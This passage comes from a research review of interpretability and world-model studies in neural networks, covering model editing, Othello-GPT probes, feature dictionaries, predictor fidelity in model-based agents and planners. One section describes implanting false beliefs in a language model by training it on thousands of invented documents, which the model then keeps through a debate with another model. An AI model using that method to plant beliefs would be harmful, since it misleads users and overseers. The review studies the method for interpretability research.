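They also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", instead of editing the weights. On the language model LLaMA, this scored 29 points higher than ROME on average. The model could often infer the consequences of a fact in the prompt, so poor reasoning alone cannot explain its failures after ROME's edits.

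### Editing in 2025 and 2026

Later work showed that even the basic success rates were too high. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested six methods on questions that a model had got wrong. The average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier tests, mainly because the earlier tests gave the model part of the answer. If the question was whom Grete Stern married, such a test would supply "Horacio" and then check whether the model continued with "Coppola". It would also cut the output off at the length of the right answer, hiding any errors after it. After 1,000 edits in a row, the success rate fell to about 10%.

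*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) compared three ways of giving Llama 3.3 70B a false belief, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. AlphaEdit, a more recent method related to ROME, often changed one aspect of the belief and left the rest. Prompting made the model act on the belief, but the model abandoned it when challenged. The third method trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbooks, written as if the claim were true. The model then used the higher temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven and took it into account when it estimated a bakery's maintenance costs. It usually kept such beliefs through a debate with another model.

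Weights can hold a new fact in a form that the model can use in many tasks. If an edited model misses the consequences of a new fact, the editing method may be at fault, which weakens the case that the model's knowledge is fractured. Successful training doesn't prove that the model stores the fact in one place, because the documents described some of its implications, and training on enough documents could also update many separate copies. Training on claims that contradict basic knowledge gave less consistent results. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

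This method also has spill-over. In early versions, the model brought up the new fact when answering unrelated questions. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by marking the invented documents with a tag and mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages.

More precise edits remain difficult. *ALOE* (2026) lists the same problems in current methods: they disturb other facts about the subject, damage knowledge outside the intended range and fail to update facts that the edit implies. It distinguishes what to write from which activations should receive it. For example, an edit to someone's birthplace has to apply to every way of asking about the birthplace without affecting answers about the person's employer.

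### Agents that pay for long connections

All the networks so far trained without any reward for being modular. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Induced Modularity and Community Detection for Functionally Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, added one. Their agent has to reach a goal on a four-by-four grid without hitting any of three balls that move at random. They gave each neuron a position on a flat surface and added a penalty to the training objective:

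λ × (sum over all connections of length × size of weight),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. During training, the algorithm also swapped the positions of neurons in the same layer whenever this shortened the connections. Neurons that work together therefore ended up close together, and connections between distant groups faded.

As λ increased, the policy network split into two modules, one for moving left and right and one for moving up and down, though they still shared some processing in the first layer. A penalty on weight size alone, without lengths or swaps, separated them less clearly.

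Soligo and colleagues then disabled each module in turn by setting all its weights and biases to −5. Without one module, the agent never moved left or right, and without the other, it never moved up or down, which is a double dissociation at the level of neurons. The loss of those moves is unsurprising, because each module's connections lead to the outputs for them. The better evidence for the dissociation is that the remaining moves were no more likely to hit a ball. About 8% of them did, compared with 9 to 11% of moves in the intact agent. The agent seldom reached the goal because it could move along only one axis.

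The agent's return was 13.7% lower than without the penalty when modules first appeared in some of the runs, and 20.6% lower by the time they appeared in every run. Developers who care only about performance would have no reason to accept this loss, so the result is weak evidence of how an unconstrained agent arranges its knowledge. The grid is also very simple, and its two axes are an obvious way to divide the task. Nobody knows whether the same penalty would give a more complicated agent a separate module for anything as useful as the consequences of its actions.

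The unpenalised agents had no visible modules in their connections. An older method, from *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2017), also relies on connections, grouping neurons in a layer that connect to similar neurons in the adjacent layers. Neither approach can detect functions that share neurons but have their own subspaces. In the example with p + q and p − q, both neurons connect to both facts, so a map of the connections shows one group. Soligo and colleagues did not search for subspaces, so even the unpenalised agents may have kept the two axes separate.

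## What probes and feature dictionaries recover about the current state

Even when a network's knowledge is hard to edit or separate, researchers may still be able to read the current state from its activations. The clearest test uses Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs along several lines, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns each square.

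### Recovering a board from a list of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network, Othello-GPT, had to predict the next square played from only the list of earlier ones, without the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because another copy trained without any games that open on C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on games that were new to it.

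The researchers then fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probes were wrong 20.4% of the time on the trained network and 26.7% of the time on a network with random weights, so training seemed to have added little. But the best nonlinear probes were wrong 1.7% of the time on the trained network and 25.4% of the time on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT's representation of the board was nonlinear "in an essential way".

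A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that linear probes are much more accurate when they classify each disc as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent) instead of black or white. These probes were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with 75.0% for black and white. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and the same rules apply to each, so it can treat every turn alike if it keeps track of "mine" and "yours".

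The first linear probes failed because no weighted sum of owner and turn separates black discs from white ones. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, and white otherwise. A linear probe cannot tell corners from corridors by the walls around a box for the same reason. A nonlinear probe can combine owner and turn itself, so its success didn't show that the network represents the colours.

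A probe can thus fail because the researcher asked for a fact in the wrong terms. For example, if a robot records whether an obstacle is ahead or behind, a linear probe for whether the obstacle is to the north could fail. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) found another unexpected choice of terms in a network that solves Sudoku puzzles, whose activations represent the puzzle by the groups of cells that the rules constrain instead of cell by cell.

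### Editing the board inside the network

To test whether Othello-GPT uses the board that the probes recover, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the nonlinear probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move it predicted and each legal move it missed as an error. Editing the activations reduced the average from 2.68 errors per board to 0.12. They repeated the test on boards that no legal game could produce, which the network could not have learned to handle from examples, and the edits reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

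Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding the linear probe's direction to the activations. This reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc. The network also has a direction for whether the latest move flipped a given disc, and subtracting it reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

These edits are stronger evidence than probe accuracy alone because they changed the network's predictions to match the edited board. The board of "mine" and "yours" therefore meets the condition given earlier for a causal world model.

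*MetaOthello* (2026) found that linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" also work on networks trained on Othello with different rules, although they are less accurate on networks trained on a mixture of games. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board. They measured how well the models' internal representations matched one another, with an accuracy of up to 99%, rather than probing each square. A match shows that the models learned something in common, but it is weaker evidence that each one tracks every disc.

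### How a messy computation can have a simple readout

Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT cannot follow a game as people do, by updating the board after every move, because it would need a layer for each move. It has eight layers, and a game can last 60 moves.

Researchers who examined OthelloGPT's neurons in 2024 concluded that the network works out the board with many independent rules, each confined to a few squares. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one example. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 both hold discs, one neuron shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This shift is often right, because a disc on A4 may have captured the discs next to it. It can be wrong if the move captured discs along a different line, and other parts of the network then have to outweigh it.

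A linear probe can easily read the board even if the network computes it from many separate rules. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and later layers work from that total. Suppose three rules add 3, 2 and −1 along the direction for "C4 is theirs". The total is 4, which the probe reads as "theirs". A different set of rules might produce the same total in another game. The probe's output depends only on the total, so the probe works equally well however many rules contributed.

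Othello-GPT therefore gives some support to two views that seem opposed, and an accurate probe is compatible with both. Ruthenis expected that when many parts of an agent use the same knowledge, that knowledge would have a stable format, and the direction for each square is such a format. Kumar and colleagues expected training to split one concept into disconnected pieces, and a separate capturing rule for each part of the board would be an example.

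Later work found that local rules describe only some neurons well. Singh and colleagues tried to predict each neuron's activation from a chain of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, these chains explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The rules fitted best in layers 5 and 6, where the network uses the board state to find legal moves, and less well in the earlier layers, which compute the board state.

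Singh and colleagues also disabled the neurons that respond to one pattern of discs that makes a move legal. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons have the effect their rules describe, but disabling them usually did not lower the probability that far, so the network must have other ways to identify the move.

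Some of the other mechanisms are not local. Singh and colleagues cite 2025 work by Maar that found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and do not follow local rules. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* reports that most of the network's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier moves, concentrate on one player's moves in nearly the same pattern in every game. The network therefore seems to combine general mechanisms with many specific rules.

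The network doesn't always need the whole board to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues recorded the first layer at which a probe could read every square correctly and the first at which the network had found all the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes found the moves at an earlier layer than the probe could read the full board, and this became more common towards the end. The network may be using a shortcut late in the game, when most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves. It still uses its representation of the board at that stage, because edits to that representation continued to change the predicted moves correctly, with an average of 0.11 errors.

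Shortcuts like this matter for side effects because an agent that uses them has less need to represent facts that don't affect its task. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compared linear probes for board features that help predict the next move with probes for features that don't. The probes for useful features did better at every layer, and the difference grew in deeper layers. It also notes evidence that Othello-GPT's model of the board is fragile when two boards allow the same legal moves. A side effect that never changes what an agent should do next may be hard to recover for the same reason, especially from the layers closest to its choice of action.

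### Probing the predictors that agents use

Othello-GPT predicts random moves rather than choosing moves to win, so it is only a stand-in for an agent. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probes two predictors built for model-based agents that play Atari games. IRIS turns each frame into 16 codes and uses a transformer to predict the next codes. DIAMOND generates the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image.

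Zhang collected 10,000 frames each from Breakout, in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and Pong, a simple form of table tennis. Zhang took the true positions and game scores from the Atari's memory. The table shows how well linear probes did on Breakout at their best layer. A perfect probe would score 1, and one that always predicted the average value would score 0.

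| What the probe used | Ball, left to right | Ball, up and down | Paddle | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| An untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled answers | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the game score are little evidence of what the predictors learned, because a linear probe can read both straight from the pixels. Only the results for the ball's position suggest that training made something easier to read. Nonlinear probes raised the probe score for the ball's left-to-right position to 0.91 for both predictors. In Pong, which has fewer objects on the screen, probes recovered the ball's position from both predictors with scores of at least 0.95.

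For IRIS, most of this information was available before the transformer made any predictions. Probes of the component that turns frames into codes scored 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, and probes of the transformer scored only 0.02 higher. Zhang suggests that the transformer mainly models how the game changes over time, which probes of single frames may miss. Predicting where a ball will go, for example, requires its direction and speed as well as its position.

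The interventions are also weaker evidence than those on Othello-GPT. Zhang added each probe's direction to the activations in the middle of IRIS's transformer and found that larger additions changed its predictions more, with a correlation of at least 0.96. But almost any disturbance to a network has a bigger effect when it is larger, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. Zhang also measured only how much the predictions changed. A stronger test would add the direction for "ball further to the right" and check whether the ball in the predicted frame moved right.

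### What the controls rule out

A probe on an untrained network shows how much of a result could come from the input alone, because random weights scramble the input without destroying all the information in it. Shuffling the answers breaks any real link between the activations and the facts, so if a probe still predicts new cases better than chance, the test is faulty.

Zhang's controls were expected to fail, but they scored too far below zero to be very informative. A cautious probe that found nothing useful would predict values close to the average and score about zero. Scores far below zero mean that the probes learned accidental patterns in their training frames. A more cautious probe might have located the ball from the pixels somewhat better than −1.31 suggests, which would shrink the predictors' advantage.

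Neither control distinguishes between facts that tend to occur together. Suppose a cleaning robot has broken a vase nearly every time it bumped into a certain table. A probe for "the vase is broken" could score well by detecting only whether the robot bumped into the table. It would then give a false alarm if the robot hit the table after someone had moved the vase to a shelf, and it would miss a vase that broke in some other way. The training data would contain few such cases, so ordinary accuracy figures would hardly reveal the problem.

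Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe with a floor, the best score possible from some simple description of the input. The share of the remaining room that a probe recovers is then

(probe's score − floor) / (highest possible score − floor).

For Othello, Garg's floor uses who placed a disc on each square and when, but ignores all captures, and it predicts about 80% of squares correctly. The linear probe for black and white reached only 74%, so its result requires no knowledge of captures. The nonlinear probe for the same labels reached 89%, which closes 45% of the gap between the floor and 100%. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" reached 98.6%, which closes 92% of the gap above its own floor of 81% and is good evidence that the network computes most of the captures. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported that a linear probe succeeded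 even on a one-layer Othello-GPT, but this result would be easier to interpret with such a floor.

Garg applied the same comparison to well-known probes of language models. A probe of Llama-2's activations predicted the coordinates of places in New York City with a score of 0.36, but the spelling of the names alone gave 0.33, perhaps because many names include a borough or a street number. For places around the world, the probe scored 0.91 and spelling only 0.61, so the activations contained much more than the names. Another probe identified users' ages with 98% accuracy, but a classifier that counted words and letter sequences in the same conversations did just as well.

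A probe can also score low because the data contain too little information about the quantity it measures. Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, then tested them on noisier studies. The probe's score for one important quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the highest score achievable from the data also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe's share of the achievable score rose slightly, from 78% to 82%. If a probe for a side effect does worse in unfamiliar situations, the agent may have too little information to determine what happened.

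### Feature dictionaries without labels

Feature dictionaries need no labels, so a dictionary might reveal terms such as "mine" and "yours" to someone who had never thought of them. Othello and chess are good tests of this because researchers know every fact about the board and can check which ones a dictionary contains.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) introduced two such tests. One measures how well the dictionary's features together can rebuild the board. The other, coverage, finds the single feature that best matches each fact, such as "F5 is mine". Chess has 768 such facts, because each of the 64 squares can hold any of 12 kinds of piece (*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, 2025).

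Both tests use the F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms. Suppose square F5 is "mine" on 100 boards, and a feature is active on 60 of those boards and 20 others. Then 75% of the boards where the feature is active are ones where F5 is mine, and the feature is active on 60% of the boards where F5 is mine. Its F1 score is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67. A feature that matched the fact exactly would score 1.

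*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) compared eight kinds of dictionary on Othello-GPT. Their F1 scores for rebuilding the board ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. A linear probe on the same layer classified 99.4% of squares correctly. Accuracy and F1 are different measures, so the comparison is approximate, but even the best dictionary seems to have lost some information that the probe could read from the activations. A 2024 report by Robert Huben and others, which the paper cites, found only 9 of 180 board features.

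Each dictionary had 8,192 directions, and about 219 were active at a time in the versions that Cao and colleagues compared. A dictionary with one direction for each possible state of each square would need only 64 active at once. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that five designs performed about equally well on the board-game tests and usually did best with 150 or fewer active directions. The number of active directions may therefore matter as much as the design.

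Dictionaries can still help when there are no labels. Cao and colleagues looked for illegal moves by measuring how far the activations shifted from one move to the next, since illegal moves tended to produce unusually small shifts. They scored the method by how often it ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one, so guessing would give 50%. The method scored 68% on the raw activations and about 75% on the features of the best dictionary. By comparison, a linear probe trained on labelled legal and illegal moves scored 94% on its own test.

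*How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025), which compares dictionaries with linear probes on Othello-GPT, argues that dictionaries can uncover more detailed and overlapping features. That would be useful for finding side effects nobody had anticipated, but someone would still have to work out what each feature means. The Othello tests make this look easier than it is, because Cao and colleagues scored their dictionaries against "mine", "theirs" and "blank", terms that researchers had already learned from probes. Such a test shows whether a dictionary contains known facts, but not whether a person looking through 8,192 unlabelled directions would have recognised them. For most agents, there is also no complete list of facts to check against.

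## Whether the agent has learned how its world changes

Probes for discs and paddles show that a network represents where things are. To work out the consequences of a plan, a reader also needs to know the dynamics, or how each action changes those things. A network can represent the present accurately and still predict the future badly, which a probe for the current state won't reveal.

### Checking a predictor against the real environment

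Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider study model-based agents. An encoder turns the agent's observations into a code z, a list of numbers that stands for the current state s. A dynamics model f̂ takes the code and an action a, and predicts the next code. In these terms, their two conditions for a faithful world model are:

f̂(z<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>) = z<sub>t+1</sub>, and z = z′ only if s = s′.

The first condition makes the predictions agree with the real environment, and the second prevents different states from sharing a code. Without the second, an encoder that gave every state the same code would count as faithful, because its next code would be trivial to predict.

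Suppose an encoder records the angle of a swinging pole but not its velocity. A pole passing through the vertical gets the same code whether it is moving left or right, which breaks the second condition. It also breaks the first, because the same code and action can lead to different next codes.

Latent rollout consistency (LRC) measures how nearly a model meets the first condition. The predictor starts from the code of an opening observation and receives the actions the agent actually took. It then predicts H steps in a row, each from its own previous prediction, without seeing the environment again. Over many episodes, the score compares the predicted codes ẑ<sub>H</sub> with the codes z<sub>H</sub> that the encoder produces from the real observations:

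LRC(H) = 1 − (total squared error of ẑ<sub>H</sub>) / (total squared distance of z<sub>H</sub> from its average).

A perfect predictor scores 100%, and one that always predicts the average code scores 0%.

One demonstration uses an exact simulator instead of a learned predictor. In the task, CartPole, a cart moves along a rail to swing a hinged pole upright, and a planner chooses actions by trying them out in the simulator. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider added random noise to the simulator's predictions but left the planner's record of the current state intact. Probes recovered the state perfectly at every noise level, while the reward fell along with the LRC.

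The opposite test kept the simulator exact and added noise to the encoder. The LRC collapsed, although probes still did well and the reward could stay high. A low LRC can therefore come from a poor encoder as well as from poor dynamics. Either fault makes the predictor's forecasts unreliable for interpretation.

### High rewards from poor predictors

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three kinds of model. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and predict rewards. TD-MPC2 learns to predict rewards and values without reconstructing anything. LeWM learns only to predict the next code, and a separate planner uses its predictions afterwards. The tasks were CartPole, Pendulum (swinging a pole upright from a fixed hinge) and Reacher (touching a target with a two-jointed arm). For each task, they trained some models on the true physical state and others on images.

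When working from images, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 often earned high rewards even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps. These errors came partly from the encoders. When probes recovered positions, their error was usually 0 to 7% of that of a control trained on shuffled answers, compared with 3 to 22% for velocities. A single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving, so the encoder has to compute velocities from several.

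To see how much this mattered, the researchers gave some image-trained CartPole models the true velocities as well. The table compares models that received one image and the velocities with models that received the full state.

| Model and input | LRC after 10 steps | LRC after 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, full state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, image and velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
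| LeWM, full state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM, image and velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

Both versions of TD-MPC2 earned almost the same reward, although one of them could predict almost nothing 30 steps ahead. LeWM, when given an image and velocities, predicted far better than either version at that range but earned much less. Swinging the pole up takes more than 30 steps, and LeWM has no trained policy to make up for prediction errors beyond that range.

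TD-MPC2 normally simulates only three steps and relies on a learned estimate of value for everything after that. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed its reward, value and policy parts and planned with the dynamics model alone, using a probe to measure how close each predicted state was to the goal. Models trained on the full state still reached about 900 of a maximum reward of about 1,000 on Pendulum and CartPole if the planner simulated enough steps. Models trained on images levelled off at about 550 on Pendulum and 400 on CartPole. Both kinds did well on Reacher, where planning one step ahead is enough.

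Predictions can also be poor when an agent receives the physical state directly instead of images. A larger version of TD-MPC2 trained this way learned 30 tasks with 11 different simulated bodies. Across the tasks, the rank correlation between reward and LRC at 30 steps was −0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero. On most of the walking tasks, the model earned close to the maximum reward with an LRC close to zero. Predictions were generally worse for tasks with more state variables.

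These tests mostly used random actions, so the models might have failed only in situations that a competent agent never encounters. The researchers therefore repeated the main comparison on each agent's own episodes and found that rewards could still be high when the LRC was low. They present the results as counterexamples to the assumption that successful control implies an accurate model, and don't claim that every successful agent has a poor model.

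### Knowledge outside the predictor

The theorem that general agents must encode accurate dynamics applies to agents that reliably achieve a wide range of multi-step goals, so these results don't necessarily contradict it. An agent that only has to balance a pole doesn't meet that condition, and even the 30-task model has fewer than three tasks per body on average.

The theorem also concerns the agent's whole policy, while LRC tests only the part designed as a world model. An agent with a poor predictor could still store accurate information about the dynamics elsewhere, such as in its value estimates.

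Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, show that value estimates can contain this information. They study model-free agents that learn Q-values. Q(s, a, g) is the total reward an agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then pursues goal g, with later rewards counting for less. Exact Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a, g) = Σ<sub>s′</sub> P(s′ | s, a) · M(s′, g),

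where M(s′, g) is the reward for arriving in state s′ plus the discounted value of continuing from there. Ordinary Q-learning takes the next states from the environment and adjusts Q until the two sides agree. Letcher and colleagues keep the trained agent's Q-values fixed and instead adjust a candidate for P, a method they call P-learning. It needs the agent's Q-values and policy and the reward for each goal.

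For example, suppose an unreliable lift takes a robot to floor A, B or C. For one goal, being on A is worth 1 and B or C is worth 0.5. If the robot's Q-value for taking the lift is 0.8, then 0.5 + 0.5 · P(A) = 0.8, so P(A) = 0.6. The remaining 0.4 could be divided between B and C in any way. For a second goal, B is worth 1 and A or C is worth 0.5. If the Q-value for that goal is 0.65, then P(B) = 0.3, which leaves P(C) = 0.1.

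When actions have random outcomes, the general guarantee needs at least as many goals as there are states, though fewer are enough if each action has only a few possible outcomes. In a deterministic world with finitely many states, one goal is enough for almost any choice of rewards. An exception is a maze with a reward only at the exit, where squares at the same distance from the exit have the same value, so an action's Q-value can't show which of those squares it leads to.

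In their experiments, the method worked with fewer goals than the theory for continuous environments requires. A Reacher agent learned just four goals, each a position for the tip of the arm. Its Q-values were rough, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the dynamics that P-learning extracted had an error of 0.00012. New policies trained entirely inside the extracted model were nearly optimal in the real environment, even when the goal was to reach a particular joint velocity, which the original agent had never learned to do.

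They also trained Reacher agents with networks of different depths and widths. The agents that earned more reward had more accurate extracted dynamics, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and error. This is compatible with the figure of −0.11 for TD-MPC2 because that figure compares different tasks and tests the built-in predictor. But the Reacher result doesn't show that TD-MPC2's value estimates contain accurate dynamics, since they might compensate for bad predictions just by ranking nearby states correctly. P-learning could test whether they contain accurate dynamics in a version of TD-MPC2 trained for several goals with one body.

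P-learning recovered the arm's velocity even though no reward depended directly on it, because velocity affects where the arm will be next. But if a side effect, such as breaking a vase, never changes the reward for any of the agent's goals, M is the same whether the vase is broken or whole, and the probability of breaking it can't be recovered from the Q-values. P-learning also requires an agent that learns Q-values and sees the full state, and Letcher and colleagues have not tested it in very large environments.

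### What a network builds on when it learns a new task

Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the shapes of their orbits. Newton explained those orbits with a law of force that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test whether a network that predicts well has also learned a general law of the kind Newton found. They reason that a network with a good model of its world should use that model when it learns something new from a few examples.

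The researchers call their test an inductive bias probe, although it trains the network rather than reading its activations. One of their worlds is a line of five positions. Each sequence of moves starts at position 1, and each move goes left, goes right or stays put, so "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on a small set of sequences to predict the label of the position where each one ends. They then record its predictions for other sequences and repeat the process with new labels.

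A network that relies on position should give the same prediction for two sequences that end in the same place, which the researchers call respecting state. Across data sets with different labels, it should also often give different predictions for two sequences that end in different places, which they call distinguishing state. Both measures are necessary because a network that always answered 0 would do perfectly on the first and fail the second.

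The test covered several kinds of network, each already trained to predict the next move on the line or in Othello. The table shows the scores for transformers and for LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network. A perfect score is 1, and an uninformative network would score 0.

| Network | Line: respects state | Line: distinguishes state | Othello: respects state | Othello: distinguishes state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
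| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

On the line, every trained network's top prediction was always a legal move, yet the transformer did poorly on the test. In Othello, training the transformer on games left the first score about the same and lowered the second. One reason is that the networks tended to treat different boards alike when the boards allowed the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the resulting boards often had discs of the wrong colour but still allowed the right set of legal moves.

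This result is consistent with linear probes recovering nearly every disc from Othello-GPT, because the two tests measure different things. The activations can encode the discs alongside other information, such as the order of the moves, and fine-tuning may build on the other information instead. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't represent the board, but better evidence that it won't use the board on a new task. Networks that scored higher were also better at learning new tasks, such as judging which player had more discs.

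Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on orbits from 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, using 1% of the true forces as examples, and it predicted the remaining forces poorly.

The researchers also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the gravitational force in 10,000 solar systems, then used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers did the same with a model that received the true masses, positions and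 velocities, the program found Newton's law every time. The differing formulas show that the transformer's predictions followed no single law. The transformer need not compute anything like these formulas, because they are only fits to its bad predictions.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to how the transformer received its data. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own random list of numbers at the start of training. The network therefore had to learn that neighbouring bins are close together in space, and it learned this only partly. Linear probes recovered the coordinates from the trained lists with an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. The network couldn't measure distance accurately enough to compute a force that depends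 on it.

Liu and colleagues' first change was to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues found that small errors build up when the network predicts many steps in a row, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off. Their second change fixed this by adding noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to cope with imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary coordinates gave better predictions than bins.

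When the network was given the last 100 positions, linear probes still recovered the size and shape of the elliptical orbit better than the forces, with an R² of about 0.998 compared with about 0.9. The third change limited the network's input to the last two positions. Probes then recovered forces with an R² of about 0.999, and the R² for the orbit's size and shape fell to about 0.9.

Two positions are enough because of how Newton's laws work over a short time step Δt:

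next position ≈ current + (current − previous) + acceleration · Δt².

In the units of this experiment, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 has an acceleration of 1 towards the sun. With a time step of 0.2, it might move from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). Without gravity, it would continue to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it back by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is on the circle. Two points aren't enough to draw the ellipse directly, so computing the force is much more useful to a network that sees only two.

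This reply weakens the conclusion that transformers can't learn Newtonian mechanics, but it covers a simpler case, with one time interval instead of two. It also relies on linear probes. Finding forces with a probe doesn't show that the network would use them to learn a new task, which is what the original study tested.

The result also complicates the idea of unconstrained training, because ordinary choices about inputs and memory affect which account of the world a network learns, even without a penalty or special architecture for readability. The first two changes improved predictions, so a developer who cared only about performance could make them. But the short window made long-range predictions worse, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two. That developer would therefore choose the long window and get a network that relies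 mainly on ellipses.

The difference would matter if something disturbed the orbit. If a spacecraft pushed an asteroid onto a new path, an ellipse fitted to its earlier positions would be wrong, but a force computed from its latest two positions would still be right. An agent's own actions can disturb its world much as this push disturbs the orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned the mechanism would cope better with situations unlike its training.

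### Planners that recognise more valid actions than they propose

Knowing the dynamics includes knowing which actions are possible. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) tested for this knowledge in versions of the language model gemma2-9b that they had fine-tuned to write plans. In one task, Blocksworld, a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks and can pick up a block only if its hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block. In Logistics, aeroplanes deliver packages. Given a starting state and a goal, the models wrote out the whole sequence of actions. On new problems of the same size, they wrote valid plans about 99% of the time.

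The researchers stopped each plan at a random step and listed every action someone might try next, including invalid ones. They fed these actions to the model one at a time and trained linear probes to tell from its activations which were valid. From the middle layers on, the probes had F1 scores of about 1. The model had received only the starting state, so it must have kept track of at least some of the changes its earlier actions had made.

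Probes for individual facts about the state perfectly recovered whether the robot's hand was empty, but did poorly on which block was on which. Emami and colleagues consider this only a partial world model. But a planner has to know which block is on which to tell whether it can lift one off the other, so the poor result may be due to the probe. They suggest the probe may have done poorly because any particular block is seldom on any other, which left few positive examples.

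The models' action probabilities revealed much less. In Blocksworld, models trained on random sequences of valid moves gave every valid next action a higher probability than every invalid one 80% of the time. The figure was 36% when those sequences never returned to an earlier state, and 9% for models trained on optimal plans. Optimal plans contain only the best move at each step, so a model trained on them learns to give low probability to all other moves, valid or not. Its probabilities therefore badly understate what it has learned.

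The gap remained on harder problems, which had six to ten blocks instead of the three to five used in training. Models trained on the plain random sequences never reached the goal, yet probes could still tell from their activations which actions were valid. Models trained on optimal plans reached the goal in 59% of problems with six blocks and 6% of those with ten. These results are good evidence that the models represent which actions are valid, but not that they use this information to plan, because the activations were not altered to see whether the plans would change.

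### Whether an internal change lasts

Researchers could use an agent's predictor to answer what-if questions. For example, they could edit its internal representation to add a vase to the table, then have it predict what happens when a robot clears the table. This works only if the predictor still represents the vase several steps later.

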